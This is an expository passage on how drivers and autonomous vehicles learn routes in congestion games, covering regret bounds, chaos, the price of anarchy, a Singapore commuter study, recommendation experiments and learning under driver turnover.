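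Unlike the uniform model, this one has infinitely many equilibria, because only the total flow has to equal b. With b = 0.4 and two groups of equal size, for example, the groups' shares could be 40 and 40 percent, or 20 and 60 percent. The drivers' starting habits and intensities determine which equilibria they can reach. Under chaos, total flow averages b over time, as in the uniform model, but a single group's average may not match its equilibrium share.

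### When differences between drivers disappear

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Regret Minimization in Population Network Games*, reach a more optimistic conclusion. In their model, the differences between agents fade and the population converges to equilibrium. Each agent keeps an average regret R for every option, meaning how much better that option would have done than the agent's own choices, and favours options with high regret according to the logit rule. The average changes at each step by

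R_next = R + (r − R)/t

where r is the latest regret and t is the number of steps so far. Agents in the same population differ in their starting regrets but receive the same feedback and use the same choice rule. As t grows, the starting value becomes a smaller and smaller part of the average. Hu and colleagues prove that the variance of regret within a population falls in proportion to 1/t², so by t = 100 it is one ten-thousandth of its initial value.

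Everyone then has the same probabilities of choosing each option, but people may still choose differently on a given day. Hu and colleagues prove that, for two broad classes of games, these probabilities approach a quantal response equilibrium, which applies the idea behind logit stochastic user equilibrium to games in general. One class is games with a potential function, which include ordinary congestion games.

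In their model, agents from different populations meet in pairs to play two-player games, which is not quite how a road network works. The analogy is reasonable if travel times rise linearly with traffic, because the delay on a road is then a sum of pairwise effects. It fails on roads where each extra car adds more delay than the last. The proofs also treat time as continuous, and none of the six games in the simulations is a route-choice game.

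The two results are compatible because one model adds up experience and the other averages it. Suppose two drivers start with different habits but have the same intensity and see the same travel times. In the model of Bielawski and colleagues, each day changes both drivers' log-odds by the same amount, so the difference between them stays constant. In the model of Hu and colleagues, averaging divides this difference by the number of days.

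Averaging past travel times also weakens drivers' reaction to each new day. In the two-road game with b = 0.4, drivers with an intensity of 35 are far beyond the stability limit if they add up past travel times. If they average them instead, the effect of one more day falls in proportion to 1/t and is within the stable range by about the fifth day.

In *Chaos persists in large-scale multi-agent learning despite adaptive learning rates*, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, Metaxas and colleagues (2023) prove that chaos can persist even when drivers' learning rates vary, because the rates in their model never fall below a fixed minimum. Drivers in the model react less strongly when one road has been clearly better and more strongly when the two have been similar.

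Like other fading reactions, this one makes drivers slow to adapt. If a new link opens after 1,000 days, it takes another 1,000 days before the new conditions make up half of a driver's average. Commuters with a constant learning rate, such as those in the Amsterdam simulations, keep their ability to adapt. But each of them learns only about the route they took, so they lack the shared feedback that removes differences in the model of Hu and colleagues. Hu and colleagues note that differences generally persist under Q-learning.

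### Learning rates as a stand-in for AVs

Michailidis and colleagues suggest that their approach could also apply to navigation software that learns. If human drivers keep to old routes while AVs quickly try a new link, the AVs might gain the kind of advantage that fast learners had in these simulations. But a high learning rate also makes a driver's travel-time estimates more sensitive to random variation. If travel times vary independently from day to day with a standard deviation of 5 minutes, the estimates of a driver with a learning rate of 0.33 fluctuate by about 2.2 minutes, compared with 0.9 minutes at a rate of 0.067. However, the fast learner needs only 6 trips to make 90 percent of the adjustment to a permanent change, while the slow learner needs 34. A well-designed AV could use a low rate in normal traffic and raise it when a road opens or closes.

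AVs may even learn more slowly than people once they are on the road. The AVs in the Kraków simulations had a learning rate of zero during the test period.

Autonomous cars in a fleet can also share data. If one car tries the new link, the whole fleet can know the link's travel time by the afternoon, whereas each simulated commuter has to try it separately. Data sharing and central coordination are both separate from how fast any one car learns.

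A single driver may also learn different things at different speeds. *Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events* (Metaxas and Sapsis, 2026) adds to the two-road model a shared belief about the risk of a major disruption on one road, such as a serious accident. The rate at which drivers update this belief is separate from how strongly they react to travel times. With both rates in the model, traffic may settle from some starting points and remain chaotic from others. An AV and a person who react equally strongly to ordinary congestion could therefore still behave differently for months after a crash.

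AVs can also change how much traffic a road carries, and *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* (2026) finds that the effect depends on speed. At 10 metres per second (36 kilometres per hour), AVs left longer gaps than human drivers and reduced the flow, while at higher speeds they increased it. Replacing human drivers with AVs like these could therefore lengthen trips on slow city streets, even if both groups learned in the same way.

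## Regret among commuters who return every day: Singapore

Drivers can still do fairly well in traffic that never settles into a stable pattern, provided they have low regret. A driver has low regret if always taking the same route would not have been much better. When the same drivers return every day and all keep their regret low, the total time they can waste is limited. A study of students travelling to school in Singapore tried to measure regret among real commuters.

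### What low regret guarantees

Picking one day at random from a record of everyone's routes over many days gives a probability distribution over traffic patterns. If no driver has any regret, this distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Drivers' routes may depend on one another, but no driver can shorten their expected trip by committing in advance to a single route.

*Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2015) gives an example with four drivers and six roads, numbered 0 to 5. A trip takes as many minutes as there are cars on the road, so four drivers on four different roads need one minute each. Suppose instead that they use only the even-numbered roads on half of the days and only the odd-numbered roads on the other half, always with two cars on one road and one on each of the other two. If every such arrangement is equally common, the average trip takes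 1.5 minutes. A driver who always took road 0 would average two minutes on even days and one minute on odd days, which also comes to 1.5. No driver has any regret, although trips take 50 percent longer than necessary and three roads are empty every day.

Roughgarden proves that waste of this kind is limited, using what he calls a smoothness argument. Let C be the total travel time on a given day and C* the total under the optimal plan. For each driver, work out how long the trip would have taken on the driver's route in the optimal plan if everyone else had driven as they did. Call the sum of these times D. Drivers without regret do no worse, on average over the days, than they would have done on any fixed route, including the one in the plan. So

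average C ≤ average D

If travel times rise linearly with the number of cars, then on every day

D ≤ (5/3)C* + (1/3)C

To see why, take a road where the travel time equals the number of cars. If the plan puts y cars there and z cars use it today, each of the y drivers would find at most z + 1 cars on the road, counting their own. For all whole numbers, y(z + 1) is at most (5/3)y² + (1/3)z², and y² and z² are the road's total travel times under the plan and today. Adding up the roads gives the inequality. Combining the two steps gives

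average C ≤ (5/3)C* + (1/3) average C

so the average total is at most 5/2 times the optimum. The drivers do not need to know the plan, and traffic does not need to settle.

Average travel time is at most 4/3 of the lowest possible average if drivers have no regret, travel times rise linearly with traffic, and each driver has a negligible effect on traffic. This is the same limit as for the price of anarchy. In the atomic game, where each driver has a noticeable effect on traffic, the limit is 2.5 without regret. It rises to about 3.6, by Roughgarden's formula, if drivers' trips take up to 25 percent longer than they would have on the best single route.

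The factor of 5/2 is probably too pessimistic for drivers who learn. Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, prove that the worst equilibria, which set this limit, are unstable under common learning rules, so drivers would almost never end up there. But they also show that low regret doesn't guarantee sensible choices, because learners can have no regret while using only routes that are always worse than some alternative. In the earlier example, two routes swap between 10 and 20 minutes from day to day. If each has a back street beside it that is always a minute slower, a driver who takes the back street on the faster side every day needs 11 minutes, while any fixed route averages at least 15. The driver therefore has negative regret, even though the main route on the same side would save a minute every day.

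### When low regret leads to equilibrium

When each driver has a negligible effect on traffic, low regret also limits how far traffic can be from user equilibrium. Blum, Even-Dar and Ligett (2010) prove in *Routing Without Regret* that if every driver's average regret shrinks to zero, then on all but a small fraction of days the average trip takes only slightly longer than the fastest routes available that day. The result holds even if drivers use different learning algorithms, and it doesn't require a particular learning rate.

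Fluctuations in traffic cause regret, as in the two-road model of Chotibut and colleagues, so regret can vanish only if the fluctuations stop. The chaotic traffic in that model is consistent with the theorem, because drivers who keep reacting strongly continue to have regret.

The theorem requires a limit on how steeply travel times can rise. Blum and colleagues give an example with two roads, one with capacity for a third of the traffic and the other for two thirds. Each road has no delay until traffic exceeds its capacity, when the delay jumps to 1. Unless the split is exact, one road is over capacity and at least a third of drivers are delayed. Traffic can shift back and forth so that each road is jammed on about half the days. Drivers then have little regret, since sticking to either road would have been just as bad, but no day is close to equilibrium.

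Convergence to equilibrium may also be slow. Blum and colleagues prove a bound for general networks under which regret must fall to one sixteenth of its previous level to halve the permitted distance from equilibrium. Standard algorithms would need 256 times as many days to guarantee that reduction in regret.

*Learning Nash Equilibria in Congestion Games* (Krichene, Drighès and Bayen, 2014) sets conditions on learning rates, which weight each day so that later days count for less. The weights must shrink to zero, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite, so 1/t works and 1/t² does not. If drivers' average regret, weighted this way, shrinks to zero, the time-averaged traffic pattern approaches equilibrium, though traffic on individual days may not.

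For daily traffic to converge as well, the learning rule must approximate the replicator equation, in which a route's share of traffic grows at a rate proportional to its advantage over the average. One such rule is Hedge, a form of multiplicative weights, with the daily weights as its learning rates. Hedge's regret guarantee also requires the sum of the squared rates to become negligible compared with the sum of the rates. Krichene and colleagues assume that drivers learn the travel times on all routes after each trip, which they consider realistic where agencies publish delays.

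Piliouras and colleagues object that such guarantees depend on assuming that drivers respond very little to delays. The usual proofs divide the learning rate by the highest congestion the network could have. If travel time rises with the fourth power of traffic, doubling the number of drivers makes this rate 16 times smaller. Drivers who react to the delays they experience may learn faster than the proofs allow and cause the oscillations or chaos seen in the two-road model.

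### Sensors on the way to school

Monnot, Benita and Piliouras (2017), in *Routing Games in the Wild*, looked for these patterns in real commutes. They used data from Singapore's National Science Experiment, in which students carried a small sensor for up to four consecutive days. The sensor used nearby Wi-Fi hotspots to record their location every 13 seconds. After cleaning, the data covered 32,588 morning trips by 15,875 students at 89 schools, from primary school to junior college. An algorithm worked out from each track whether the student had travelled by train, bus or car.

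Of the 9,352 students with at least two recorded trips, about 65 percent always used public transport or always went by car. Among students who kept to one mode, about 94 percent also kept to the same route. Some of the apparent changes of mode are probably errors by the algorithm that identifies the mode, which is about 85 percent accurate. If its errors are independent, it would label two trips correctly only about 72 percent of the time.

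Nobody can calculate a commuter's regret directly, because that would require the travel time on every route the commuter did not take. Monnot and colleagues instead compared each student with schoolmates who

- lived in the same 400-metre square,
- left home in the same 20-minute window on the same day,
- went to the same school, and
- also used public transport, or also went by car.

A student's "imitation-regret" is how much longer their trip took than the fastest trip in their group. Among students who were not the fastest, the median was 4 minutes 40 seconds and the mean about 6 minutes, on trips averaging about 29 minutes. Most groups were pairs, so including the fastest students, who have zero regret by definition, would lower the mean to roughly three and a half minutes.

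### How much of the regret is real

Imitation-regret compares each trip with the fastest one in the group that day, while ordinary regret compares it with the best single route over the whole period. Imitation-regret is larger because different students can be lucky on different days, but it misses any fast route that no schoolmate in the group used.

Chance alone could produce figures like these. Suppose two schoolmates take the same bus route, and their travel times vary independently around the same average, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 minutes. A missed bus, a longer walk to the stop or a red light could contribute to such variation. The slower student would take 5.6 minutes longer on average, and the median difference would be 4 minutes 46 seconds. Both figures are close to those from Singapore, although neither student could have chosen a better route.

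In 230 groups, the same students appeared together on at least two days, and in 113 of these (49 percent) the same student was fastest every time. Monnot and colleagues see some consistency in this. But if each group were a pair observed on two days, chance alone would make the same student faster both times in half of all cases. Much of the measured regret may therefore be daily variation that no choice of route would have removed.

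Chance is a weaker explanation for the largest differences. Monnot and colleagues report that 95 percent of students had at most 22 minutes of imitation-regret, whereas the corresponding figure in the bus example is about 14 minutes. Some students therefore probably took much slower routes or made a stop that the data do not identify.

### The inefficiency estimate of 1.34

Monnot and colleagues also estimated how much congestion lengthened trips overall. They divided recorded travel times by the times the same trips would take under ideal conditions, and called the ratio the "stress of catastrophe". For cars, they used the best-case time from Google's route planner as the ideal, and for public transport, they removed the time spent waiting at stops and stations.

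| | Mean ideal trip | Recorded time relative to ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | 11 min 49 s | 1.86 |
| Public transport | 28 min 18 s | 1.18 |
| All trips | 21 min 4 s | 1.34 |

Even under the best routing plan, trips in a busy city cannot be faster than on empty roads, so total travel time at the system optimum is at least the ideal total. The ratio of actual travel time to the optimum is therefore at most 1.34, if the ideal times are accurate. Monnot and colleagues contrast this with the worst-case price of anarchy of about 2.15 for the travel-time formulas that engineers commonly use. A ratio of 2.15 would have added about 17 minutes to the average trip.

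The estimate does not separate delay caused by selfish route choice from unavoidable delay. On roads A and B, a lone driver would take A and arrive in 5 minutes, while everyone needs 16.4 minutes at user equilibrium. The stress of catastrophe is about 3.3, but the price of anarchy is only 1.11, and better routing could save each driver just 1.6 minutes on average. A high stress of catastrophe may only mean that too many people are travelling at once. Monnot and colleagues designed it to capture this problem, which the price of anarchy does not measure.

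The overall figure also makes the roads look better than they are, because more than half of the trips were by public transport. For cars alone the upper limit is 1.86, much closer to the theoretical worst case. Monnot and colleagues cite a parallel study of roads in eastern Massachusetts that estimated the price of anarchy itself, at about 1.5 on average. That estimate depends more heavily on a model, because the researchers had to infer drivers' travel-time functions from speed data. A weakness of the Singapore sample is that few of the schools are in the city centre, where many adults work.

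### Habit, tolerance or ignorance

The 94 percent figure is evidence against the kind of no-regret learner that draws a route at random every morning. A commuter who chose one route with 75 percent probability and another with 25 percent each day would repeat the previous day's choice only 62.5 percent of the time. The Singapore commuters were also much more consistent than the Bonn students in the laboratory, who changed roads in about a quarter of rounds.

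No-regret learning can still produce stable habits. *Taming the Exponential Action Set* (2023) reviews a 2009 result that, in games with whole vehicles, drivers who learn by multiplicative weights can each settle on one route. Four days of data are not enough to tell whether the students formed their habits by learning. They might have tried several routes in their first month at school, or followed an older sibling and never tried another.

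Satisficing would look much the same. In Minneapolis, 90 percent of commuters took a route within five minutes of the fastest, and a student who tolerates five extra minutes has no reason to experiment. Monnot and colleagues offer two other explanations for high regret: students may not know the fastest route, or they may care about cost, air conditioning or travelling with friends. Comparing car and public transport users gives some support to the second explanation. In about 80 percent of the more than 1,400 groups that included both, the fastest student went by car, and public transport users took about eight and a half minutes longer than the fastest car user. Most of them must know that cars are faster, but in Singapore the licence to own a car often costs more than the car itself.

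An experiment could distinguish these explanations. If researchers told students about a schoolmate's faster route, those who had lacked information would switch, while those who were satisfied or had other preferences would stay. If the difference in travel time had been due to chance, students who switched would save no time. An AV with good traffic data would remove only the regret that comes from missing information.

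### What a driver finds out after a trip

Learning algorithms also do worse with less information. In theory, with five routes, an algorithm given only the result of the route it chose needs about five times as many days to reach the same average regret as one given the results of all five, and this factor grows in proportion to the number of routes.

In 2019, Sessa, Bogunovic and colleagues (2019), in *No-Regret Learning in Unknown Games with Correlated Payoffs*, tested this on the Sioux Falls network. Each of 528 agents had to send a certain amount of traffic from one place to another by one of five routes. In the main test, 100 agents learned over 100 rounds, while the others took the shortest route regardless of congestion. The learners used one of four algorithms:

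| Algorithm | What the agent learns after each round | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge | Travel times on all its routes | Benchmark for the best achievable result |
| GP-MW | Its own travel time and the traffic on roads it could have used | Clearly lower than for the two below |
| Q-BRI | The same as GP-MW | Higher |
| EXP3.P | Its own travel time only | Higher |

GP-MW, the paper's new algorithm, assumes that similar traffic produces similar travel times, so it can use the traffic counts from each trip to estimate how long the other routes would have taken. Q-BRI received the same information and did worse, so GP-MW's advantage did not come from the data alone. As more agents learned, congestion fell under Hedge and GP-MW but not under the other two algorithms, which learned too slowly.

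A commuter without a phone has roughly the same information as EXP3.P, which learns only from the routes it chooses. A navigation service is closer to Hedge, although no real service has Hedge's exact data on how long each trip would have taken on the other route. The difference between human drivers and AVs may therefore depend less on how well they reason than on whether they have information about the roads they did not take.

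### Following a recommended route

Drivers can also leave the analysis to a service that recommends routes. A recommendation policy is "obedient" if the recommended route always has the shortest expected travel time, given what the recommendation reveals. Traffic that follows such a policy is in a correlated equilibrium. This is a stricter condition than a coarse correlated equilibrium because drivers may reconsider after hearing the advice. The lottery over even and odd roads would fail this test because a driver told to take road 2 would know that road 3 was empty.

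*An Experimental Study on Learning Correlated Equilibrium in Routing Games* (Zhu and Savla, 2022) tested whether people follow obedient recommendations. Thirty-three students at the University of Southern California each played 100 rounds alone, with simulated drivers as the rest of the traffic. There were three routes and five possible traffic conditions, such as an accident on one route. In each round, the participant saw the forecast travel times under every condition, a recommended route and a rating of the recommendation service out of 5. Only the service had access to the actual condition. After choosing, the participant saw the actual travel times and reviewed the recommendation, and the reviews updated the rating. If everyone followed the recommendations, average travel time would be about 13 percent lower than if drivers knew only how likely each condition was.

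The rating started at 2.5 in every session, and in the last sessions it rose to about 4.67. Over the whole experiment, participants followed about 87 percent of recommendations, and this share increased almost linearly with the rating.

The experiment's design weakens this result. Zhu and Savla told participants to follow the advice with a likelihood proportional to the rating, so a rating of 4.67 out of 5 would mean following it 93 percent of the time. The review slider was set to 5 unless the participant moved it, and 24 of the 33 participants gave a 5 in at least half of their rounds. Each participant received 10 dollars for attending and up to 10 more for making choices similar to those of earlier participants, so they earned nothing extra for shorter trips.

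Evidence that regret drove the ratings is weaker still. Regret here meant how much longer the recommended route took than the fastest one. Across all 3,300 rounds, Zhu and Savla found no good fit between average regret and the rating. After they discarded about half the data, regret explained 62 percent of the variation. In a survey afterwards, 21 participants said they followed the advice whenever the rating was above a certain level, which averaged about 4.2. This rule resembles satisficing more than a calculation of regret.

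The experiment grew out of a theorem in *Convergence in a Repeated Non-atomic Routing Game with Partial Signaling* (Zhu and Savla, 2022). The theorem concerns parallel roads and a routing service whose users ignore its advice more often when their average past regret is high. If the service's policy is obedient, users eventually follow it almost all the time. This holds even if some drivers do not use the service and choose their routes by forecasting what its users will do. The model averages regret over all users, as a public rating does, so a driver often sent down a slow road would keep following the service's advice as long as the average user had no regret.

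## Learning when drivers keep being replaced

The guarantees for drivers with low regret assume that the same people return every day. In a real city, people change jobs, move house or buy an AV, and others take their place on the road. Lykouris, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) studied how much turnover a game can tolerate before selfish learning becomes very wasteful in *Learning and Efficiency in Games with Dynamic Population*. They proved that the tolerable share of newcomers hardly shrinks as the number of drivers grows. However, city traffic only partly meets the proof's conditions, and the proof's constants are very unfavourable.

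### One hundred new drivers a day

Suppose 10,000 people drive to work, and each has a 1 percent chance of leaving for good after each day's trip. A newcomer replaces each driver who leaves. On average, 100 new drivers arrive each day and a driver stays for 100 days. At any time, about 18 percent of the drivers have made the trip 20 times or fewer. The probability that nobody leaves on a given day is 0.99^10,000, or about 2 in 10⁴⁴.

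Replacing one percent of drivers a day is fast for commuters, since it means they keep the same trip for an average of only 100 working days, or about five months. But even if they kept it for an average of 1,000 working days, or four years, ten would leave on a typical day, and only about one day in 22,000 would pass without any change.

Turnover breaks the smoothness argument for fixed drivers, which compares each driver's trips with the route that the optimal plan assigns to them. If the drivers never change, the plan doesn't either, so a driver who has no regret about any single route has none about the planned one. With turnover, the best plan may put the same driver on road A one month and road B the next, so low regret about each road separately no longer implies low regret about the plan.

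For example, road A takes 10 minutes and road B takes 20 for the first 100 days. Newcomers from another suburb then crowd onto A, and the two travel times swap for the next 100 days. Each road averages 15 minutes, so a driver who always takes A has no regret, even though switching to B after day 100 would have cut the driver's average to 10 minutes. A learner who adds up past travel times could easily keep taking A, because A's total is 1,000 minutes lower by day 100 and the totals take another 100 days to even out.

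*Equilibria under Dynamic Benchmark Consistency in Non-Stationary Multi-Agent Systems* (Crippa, Gur and Light, 2025) simulates a similar situation with two sellers who choose between a high and a low price. Halfway through the season, customers become more sensitive to price, and the equilibrium changes from both sellers charging the high price to both charging the low one. The sellers use Exp3, a standard no-regret algorithm that learns only from its own results. They converge to the first equilibrium but do not reach the second before the season ends.

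Newcomers have an additional problem because they have no experience of the roads. A person without a navigation service has to use some of their first trips to learn how long each route takes, whereas a new AV could start with its fleet's records.

### Regret over every stretch of days

In the model of Lykouris and colleagues, n players repeat a game for T rounds. After each round, each player leaves independently with probability p, and a new player replaces them. In a route-choice game, players differ in where their trips start and end, so a driver who starts a job elsewhere counts as a new player. The model allows newcomers to have any trips, including those that cause the most trouble.

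Ordinary regret covers only the whole period, so the researchers use adaptive regret, which Elad Hazan and C. Seshadhri formalised in 2007. For the stretch from day u to day v − 1, it is

R(u, v) = Σ (time on the route taken on day d) − min over routes r of Σ (time on route r on day d)

with both sums running from d = u to d = v − 1. The driver who always took A has zero regret over 200 days, but 1,000 minutes of regret over the last 100. An adaptive learner's regret must grow more slowly than the length of the stretch, wherever the stretch begins.

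Several algorithms achieve this. Lykouris and colleagues base their calculations on AdaNormalHedge, a variant of Hedge that Haipeng Luo and Robert Schapire published in 2015. Its expected regret over a stretch of L days ending on day v is at most

C_R √(L ln(Nv))

where N is the number of routes and C_R is a constant below 2. The unit is the longest possible trip. With two routes, C_R = 1 and a driver's first 100 days, the limit is about 23 units in total, or 0.23 a day. On roads A and B from the earlier sections, where the longest possible trip takes 38 minutes, this is almost 9 minutes a day. The algorithm may do much better in practice, but the guarantee means little to someone who stays for only 100 days.

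Adaptive algorithms generally give less weight to old experience. Lykouris and colleagues cite an experiment in which people also gave more weight to recent events, which makes adaptive learning a more plausible description of people. But the drivers with memory loss in the two-road learning model showed that forgetting alone does not produce low regret.

### A plan that rarely changes for any one driver

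The efficiency proof has three conditions:

- Every driver has low adaptive regret.
- The game is smooth relative to any feasible plan, and not only relative to the optimal one.
- There is a series of nearly optimal plans in which each driver's own route seldom changes.

Optimal plans can easily fail the last condition. A planner could divide 10,000 drivers evenly between two identical roads by listing them alphabetically and sending alternate names to A and B. If Aaron, who is first on the list, leaves and Zoe joins at the end, all the remaining drivers move up one place and change road. Both plans are optimal, but a driver could never learn to follow them. It would be better to give Zoe Aaron's road and keep everyone else where they were.

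The next step is to add up regret along a plan that changes. If a driver's planned route changes K times in T days, the plan divides the period into K + 1 stretches with a fixed route in each. Adaptive regret limits the loss in every stretch, and the total is at most

C_R √((K + 1) T ln(NT))

Without the constant and the logarithm, regret totals 32 units over one stretch of 1,000 days and 100 units over ten stretches of 100 days (10 units each). The average daily regret therefore depends on how long a driver's planned route typically stays the same.

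Smoothness then turns this regret into a limit on total travel time. Let C be the average daily total, C* the average total under the stable plans, and R the drivers' average total regret about their planned routes. For linear travel times,

C ≤ (5/3)C* + (1/3)C + R

and therefore C ≤ (5/2)C* + (3/2)R. With no regret, this is the limit of 5/2 that holds for fixed drivers. As before, the plans serve only as a comparison in the proof.

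### Stable plans from the theory of privacy

Giving each newcomer the predecessor's route is not enough if newcomers can travel anywhere in a large network. To find stable plans in this case, Lykouris and colleagues use differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and co-authors introduced in 2006 to protect people with records in a database. A differentially private program adds randomness to its answers so that changing one person's data hardly changes the probability of any answer. The proof uses differential privacy only for this insensitivity to individual data.

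A driver's own route obviously has to depend on their destination. The researchers therefore use joint differential privacy, which limits the effect of one driver's data on the routes of everybody else. For each driver i and each set S of possible routes for the others, it requires

Pr(the others' routes are in S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(the others' routes are in S if i has a different trip) + δ

The small numbers ε and δ set the strength of the protection. If ε is at most ½, changing one driver's trip changes any of these probabilities by at most h = 2ε + δ, plus a small allowance for occasions when the program fails.

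The planner can use this overlap to avoid unnecessary changes. When one driver leaves, the planner keeps everyone else's routes with probability at least 1 − h, while still choosing each day's plan with the probabilities that the private program prescribes. Over T days, one driver's place in the game therefore sees an expected number of changes of at most

pT(1 + nh)

With 10,000 drivers, 1 percent turnover and h = 1/10,000, this is two changes per 100 days, one from the driver's own departure and one from all other departures combined.

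For roads, the researchers use a private program that Ryan Rogers and co-authors had designed for congestion games. Stronger privacy makes the plan more stable but less efficient. In a very large game, the plan can be both stable and efficient, because each driver adds so little to congestion that some randomness does little harm.

Lykouris and colleagues build stable plans more directly for auctions and for sharing internet bandwidth. In one type of auction, the planner rounds bidders' values into levels and reassigns an item only to a bidder on a higher level. The planner gives up small improvements to avoid disruption, much as a driver with an indifference band does. The permitted turnover in these auctions does not depend on the number of bidders.

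### How much turnover the theorem permits

For roads with linear travel times, Lykouris and colleagues prove that total travel time is at most

(5/2)(1 + η)

times the total for the optimal plans, for any chosen margin η > 0, if

p ≤ C η⁴ / (m¹⁰ ln T)

Here m is the number of roads. The factor C depends on how much the roads differ and shrinks only with a power of the logarithm of n. Computer scientists describe such a limit as 1/polylog(n). If a two-road city grows from 10,000 drivers to a million, the permitted share of newcomers falls to about a third, so the permitted number of newcomers per day rises about thirtyfold.

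In a simpler scheme used for comparison, someone announces every change and all drivers start learning afresh. Changes are 1/(np) days apart on average, so the average regret is roughly √(np), ignoring constants and logarithms. For regret to stay within 10 percent of the longest possible trip, np can be at most 0.01, or one replacement per 100 days among all 10,000 drivers.

The table compares restarting with the best case for a stable plan, in which a driver's planned route changes only when that driver leaves. In that case, average regret is roughly √p. A value of 1 or more places no limit on regret, because regret cannot exceed the longest possible trip.

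| Chance of leaving per day | New drivers per day | Average stay (days) | Regret with restarts, √(np) | Regret with a stable plan, √p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 100 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.03 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 10,000 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 0.0001% | 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.001 |

On this rough scale, 100 newcomers a day do as little harm with a stable plan as one newcomer every 100 days does with restarts. The best case is realistic for two roads that all drivers can use, because newcomers can take over their predecessors' roads.

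The general theorem for congestion games is much weaker at this size. For two identical roads with travel times proportional to traffic, 10,000 drivers, η = 0.1 and C_R = 1, the formulas in the proof give a p of about 10⁻¹⁷, or roughly one replacement in the whole city every 20 billion years. Restarting would allow far more replacements, even with its constants included. The same formulas imply that the private plan would become stable enough to help only with more than ten trillion drivers.

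The number of roads matters even more. Doubling it divides the permitted turnover by 1,024, and going from two roads to the 76 links of the Sioux Falls test network divides it by about 6 × 10¹⁵. The researchers wanted to show how the limit grows with the population and did not try to find the best constants, so these numbers do not predict when real traffic would deteriorate. But the theorem does not guarantee that a city with 1 percent daily turnover is safe.

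The theorem also requires every road to become slower as traffic increases, which excludes the two wide roads in Braess's network. An appendix extends the results to polynomial travel times, and to more general ones with an additional error term.

### A less demanding test for learners

Foster, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Learning in Games*, weakened the condition on drivers. They require only low approximate regret, which means that for a chosen ε between 0 and 1,

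(1 − ε) × (driver's total travel time) ≤ (total time on the planned routes) + (1 + K)A/ε

where K is again the number of changes in the planned route, and A depends on the learning algorithm. If the planned routes average 15 minutes and ε = 0.1, the driver may average 16.7 minutes plus a share of the last term. For a plan that doesn't change, this share falls nearly in proportion to the number of days, while the usual limit on average regret falls with the square root. Waiting four times as long therefore cuts it to about a quarter instead of a half.

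Ordinary Hedge passes this test when the plan is fixed. For changing plans, Foster and colleagues add a small random component that keeps every route's probability away from zero. Without it, a driver who had avoided road B for years might need a very long time to return. This algorithm, Noisy Hedge, is simpler than AdaNormalHedge and needs less memory.

The relaxed test also permits more turnover. If γ is the shortest possible trip divided by the longest, and κ is the number of drivers whose planned routes change when one driver leaves, the permitted rate rises from

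ε²γ² / (κ ln(dT)) to ε²γ / (κ ln(dT))

where d is the number of routes and constant factors are left out. On roads A and B, the shortest trip takes 5 minutes and the longest 38, so drivers could turn over 7.6 times as fast. In the best case of κ = 1, with ε = 0.1 and a period of 10,000 days, the new formula allows about 1.3 newcomers a day among 10,000 drivers. This is a plausible number for a stable workforce, though far below 100. (The travel times on A and B are quadratic, so the limit on waste would differ from 5/2.)

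In exchange, the guarantee on travel time is looser. For linear travel times and an exactly optimal plan, the limit rises from 2.5 times the optimum to 2.94 times if ε = 0.1, and to 2.54 times if ε = 0.01.

### What drivers need to know

In both papers, drivers in a changing population find out after each trip how long every route would have taken. Foster and colleagues also study learners who see only their own travel time, but with a fixed set of players. Neither paper therefore covers a changing population of commuters who learn only from the roads they use. Navigation services narrow this gap by giving drivers estimated travel times for routes they didn't take.

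A guarantee can also depend on which algorithm the other drivers use. *Last-Iterate Equilibrium Learning in Symmetric Congestion Games under Semi-Bandit Feedback* (2026) presents an algorithm for players who observe only the roads they have taken. If everybody uses it, expected regret over T rounds grows no faster than T^(2/3), so the bound on average regret halves when the number of rounds increases eightfold.

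The same algorithm can fail against a player who does not learn at all. When two players choose between two identical roads and one always takes road A, the learner's total regret grows in proportion to T, so the average never approaches zero. The paper proposes that players monitor their own regret and switch to a different algorithm if it grows too large. An AV among habitual human drivers is in a similar position to the learner, so good results from simulations where all vehicles run the same software are weak evidence about mixed traffic.

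### Commuters as adaptive learners

Human drivers probably do not meet the condition on adaptive regret. Many commuters in Minneapolis did not return to their old crossing when the new bridge opened, and most students in Singapore repeated the same route every day. Such habits do little harm while traffic stays the same, but after a permanent change they can produce regret for as long as the driver keeps the old route.

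The proof allows for some of this. If drivers keep an average regret of two minutes per trip because they tolerate slightly slower routes, the inequality for C adds at most three minutes to the limit on the average trip. In a city where trips average 15 minutes under the optimal plan, the limit would rise from 37.5 to 40.5 minutes. The larger problem is that the limit is already very weak at 37.5 minutes.

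Drivers who react too strongly can do much worse than the limit. Piliouras and colleagues consider two identical roads where travel time rises as a power of traffic. For the fourth power, total travel time can approach 2⁴ = 16 times the optimum when learning sends nearly everyone to the same road each day. The equilibrium on these roads is optimal, and the same people drive every day, so turnover does not cause the inefficiency. Such learners have high regret, so the efficiency theorem does not apply to them.

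Even when drivers have low adaptive regret, the theorem limits only total travel time. Traffic need not settle into an equilibrium, and one group may bear most of the excess delay, which a citywide average would hide. In the example with 1 percent turnover, if total travel time were 10 percent above the optimum and all the excess fell on drivers who had made 20 or fewer trips, their trips would take about 55 percent longer than the optimal average. This assumes that every trip would take the same time under the optimal plan.

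The model is too pessimistic about cities in another respect, because its adversary can choose the worst possible newcomers, whereas real newcomers mostly resemble the people they replace. If half of all commuters come from the north and each newcomer is equally likely to come from either side, the number from the north varies around 5,000 with a standard deviation of only 50. Hundreds of drivers may be replaced each week while the traffic pattern stays almost the same. Ordinary turnover probably disrupts learning less than a new housing estate or a large employer's move.

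### Following a moving equilibrium

Crippa and colleagues go beyond total travel time and examine whether players' behaviour follows the equilibria of a changing game. They compare each player's results with those of the best sequence of actions that has a limited number of changes. For a driver, that might be the best schedule with at most three route changes in a year. A player can do well by this measure by restarting an ordinary no-regret algorithm at suitable intervals.

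If the number of changes in the game grows more slowly than the number of rounds, then under mild conditions the players' behaviour stays close, on average, to the coarse correlated equilibria of the current game, which are the patterns that drivers without regret can produce. But any change in any player's payoffs counts as a change in the game, so with 10,000 drivers and 1 percent turnover, the game would change almost every day and the result would not apply. The result better fits a city with occasional large changes, such as a new bridge every few years.

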